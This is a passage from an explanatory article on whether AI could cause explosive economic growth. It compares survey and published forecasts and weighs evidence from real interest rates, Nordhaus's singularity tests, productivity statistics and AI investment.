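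Some participants had more specific reasons to expect that AI's benefits wouldn't show up in GDP. AI could make a service such as medical diagnosis so cheap that spending on it falls. If most of the income went to a few rich people, consumers might not buy everything that firms could produce.

A few economists considered very fast growth. One thought that consumption, natural resources and politics would limit sustainable growth to about 20% a year. Another gave 20% growth as the best case for 2050. They gave the loss of the entire economy as the 10th percentile because they saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and added that such numbers become "somewhat meaningless".

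High forecasts can also rest on base rates. One superforecaster took American growth of 5.3% a year from 1949 to 1969 and multiplied it by 1.5 to forecast 8% growth under moderate AI progress.

The survey's website displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have kept their answers too close to it. Davidson had made a similar complaint about an earlier survey of growth experts. Nobody has tested how much the answers would change if participants saw growth models or a longer history instead.

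### Forecasts of much faster growth

Published forecasts differ far more than the survey's medians. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, while Korinek's scenarios reach 18% growth a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. Predictions of double-digit growth are common in the AI industry. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic; Sholto Douglas, a researcher there; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*.

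The table adds figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the bank Goldman Sachs.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points of extra productivity growth a year |
| OECD | 0.4 to 1.3 points of extra productivity growth a year |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points of extra growth a year |
| Amodei | Growth of 10–15% a year |
| Korinek | Growth of up to 18% a year |
| Aschenbrenner | Growth of 30% a year or more |
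| Douglas | An economy that doubles, perhaps yearly, in the 2030s |

Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) calculates that, at the top of the OECD's range, American GDP would be a little more than 13% larger after ten years than it otherwise would be. At 30% growth a year, the economy would expand by that much in under six months.

Much of this gap comes from forecasters' different assumptions about AI. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), Cunningham points out that most academic forecasts assume AI will not improve. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, for example, start from estimates of which tasks GPT-4 could do with some extra software. Korinek and Donghyun Suh, by contrast, model what happens once AI can do all human work.

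Cunningham is probably right about published forecasts, but Karger and colleagues show that his explanation is incomplete. When they told economists to assume very capable AI, the median forecast for the late 2040s rose by only one point.

The highest forecasts are also less well supported than their precision suggests. Amodei and Aschenbrenner say only that growth could reach these rates. Douglas advises people to plan for "economic doublings" but doesn't say how long each would take. OODA Loop reads the phrase as growth of 100% a year. Korinek's figure comes from an economic model, but it describes a scenario and isn't a prediction that it will happen.

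### What interest rates imply

Investors lose money if they misjudge future growth, so bond prices may reveal what they expect. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that expectations of explosive growth should raise real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. (Halperin later helped run the survey.)

People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Firms that expect explosive growth also want to borrow to build factories and data centres. Less saving and more borrowing raise interest rates. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so that expectation should raise rates too.

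Economists often describe the link between growth and interest rates with this formula:

r = ρ + γ·g

Here r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth in consumption per person, ρ measures people's impatience, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Actual rates are far below that. At the end of 2025, inflation-protected US government bonds paid slightly under 2% a year above inflation for ten years, and about 2.6% for thirty. The ten-year rate had been about −1% in 2021, but it rose mostly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. Chow and colleagues found in 2023 that real rates have tended to be higher when people expected faster growth, and concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years.

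Low rates are good evidence that investors don't confidently expect an explosion, but much weaker evidence that they give it no chance. Suppose they expect growth of 2% for twenty years, and then either ten more years at 2% or ten years at 30%. The formula, applied to the average value of a thirty-year bond across the two outcomes, gives these rates:

| Chance of ten years at 30% growth | Thirty-year real interest rate |
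|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

A 10% chance raises the rate by only about 0.3 points. The effect is small because savers mainly care about the future in which they don't become rich and will need the money. Government deficits or a change in central bank policy could easily hide a difference of that size. Investors could therefore agree with Davidson's lower bound of 10% without it showing clearly in the bond market.

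The formula also assumes that bond buyers share in the growth. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, workers who feared losing their wages might save more, which would push interest rates down. And if growth brought valuable new goods, extra consumption might lose value more slowly than the formula assumes.

Investors may also be wrong. A trader who expects explosive growth can bet on higher interest rates but might lose money for years before the bet pays off, so a few well-informed traders may not move the market much.

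Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term US bond yields fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. If those releases had made investors expect explosive growth sooner, yields should have risen. The fall could mean that the new systems disappointed investors or made a catastrophe seem less likely.

### Nordhaus's tests

An approaching explosion might also show up in ordinary economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what to look for. In his model, cheaper computing makes growth accelerate without limit only if consumers readily switch from other goods to digital ones, or if firms can easily replace workers with machines.

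If firms can do this easily, productivity should grow faster and faster as computers get cheaper. The share of income going to owners of capital rather than workers should also rise, and computers and software should make up a growing part of all capital.

Most of Nordhaus's tests gave evidence against an approaching singularity. Productivity growth, for instance, was not speeding up. Capital's share of income and computing's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that he thought any singularity was probably a century or more away.

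His data end before generative AI. The newer figures below are mostly the starting points that Karger and colleagues gave to participants.

| Indicator for the United States | Recent figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour worked | 1.9% a year, average for the five years to 2025 | About 2.1% a year since 1947 |
| Growth of total factor productivity | 1.0% a year, average for the five years to 2025 | About 2% a year after the Second World War |
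| Share of income that doesn't go to workers | 44.5% in 2025 | Under 40% in 2000 |

Productivity growth still fails the test, because its five-year average is no higher than its long-run average. Some quarters have been fast, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics initially estimated that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, but quarterly figures vary widely.

Capital's share of income passes the test, but much of its rise came before generative AI, and economists have other explanations, such as the growing market power of large firms. The rise is also slow. Economists in the survey expect workers' share to fall from 55.5% to 50% by 2050, and at that pace it would reach zero in about 250 years. In the rapid scenario, AI experts expect it to fall to 40% by 2050, and at that pace it would reach zero in about 90 years.

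Investment in computing has changed the most since Nordhaus wrote. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $448 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to an Epoch estimate cited by Karger and colleagues. That is about 1.5% of American GDP, though not all of it went on AI or on projects in the United States. In 2023, Goldman Sachs thought American investment in AI might approach 1% of GDP by 2030. Tom's Hardware reported that, after the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion during the year, or about 2.3% of GDP.

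This spending shows that the companies expect large profits from AI, but not that AI is already making the rest of the economy more productive. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody uses it. Jones and Tonetti found that computers' share of business income has fallen since 2000, which suggests that computing still can't easily replace other inputs.

### Why the lack of acceleration is weak evidence

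No AI can yet do nearly all human work, so Davidson and others who make the conditional forecast expect ordinary growth today, just as sceptics do. Ordinary growth today is therefore almost no evidence about what would happen if AI could do that work.

Existing AI could hardly have changed the national figures much so far. Karger and colleagues estimate that people used generative AI in about 3.4% of American working hours in 2024. Even if it had doubled what people got done in those hours, total output would have been only about 3% higher, with the gain spread over several years. Economists expect the share of working hours to reach about 10% by 2030.

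The lack of acceleration is stronger evidence against an explosion soon than against a later one. Suppose there would be a 30% chance of seeing growth clearly speed up by now if an explosion were going to start by 2035, and a 5% chance if it were not. Someone who gave an explosion by 2035 a probability of 10% should then lower it to about 7.6%. The 30% and 5% are guesses, but the 30% would be much lower for an explosion in the 2080s, so today's figures would barely change that forecast.

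Slow growth is also a reason to doubt that high test scores mean AI can do most jobs. Growth may be slow because firms are taking time to adopt what AI can already do, or because the tests leave out much of what jobs require. In the second case, AI that can do nearly all human work is further away than the scores suggest.

National growth could look normal for years even if the conditional forecast were correct, so individual industries may provide a better early test. Suppose AI took over nearly all the work of designing chips, building factories and running them, at a price firms could afford. If those industries still grew no faster than before, despite strong demand for their products, that would be serious evidence against explosive growth.
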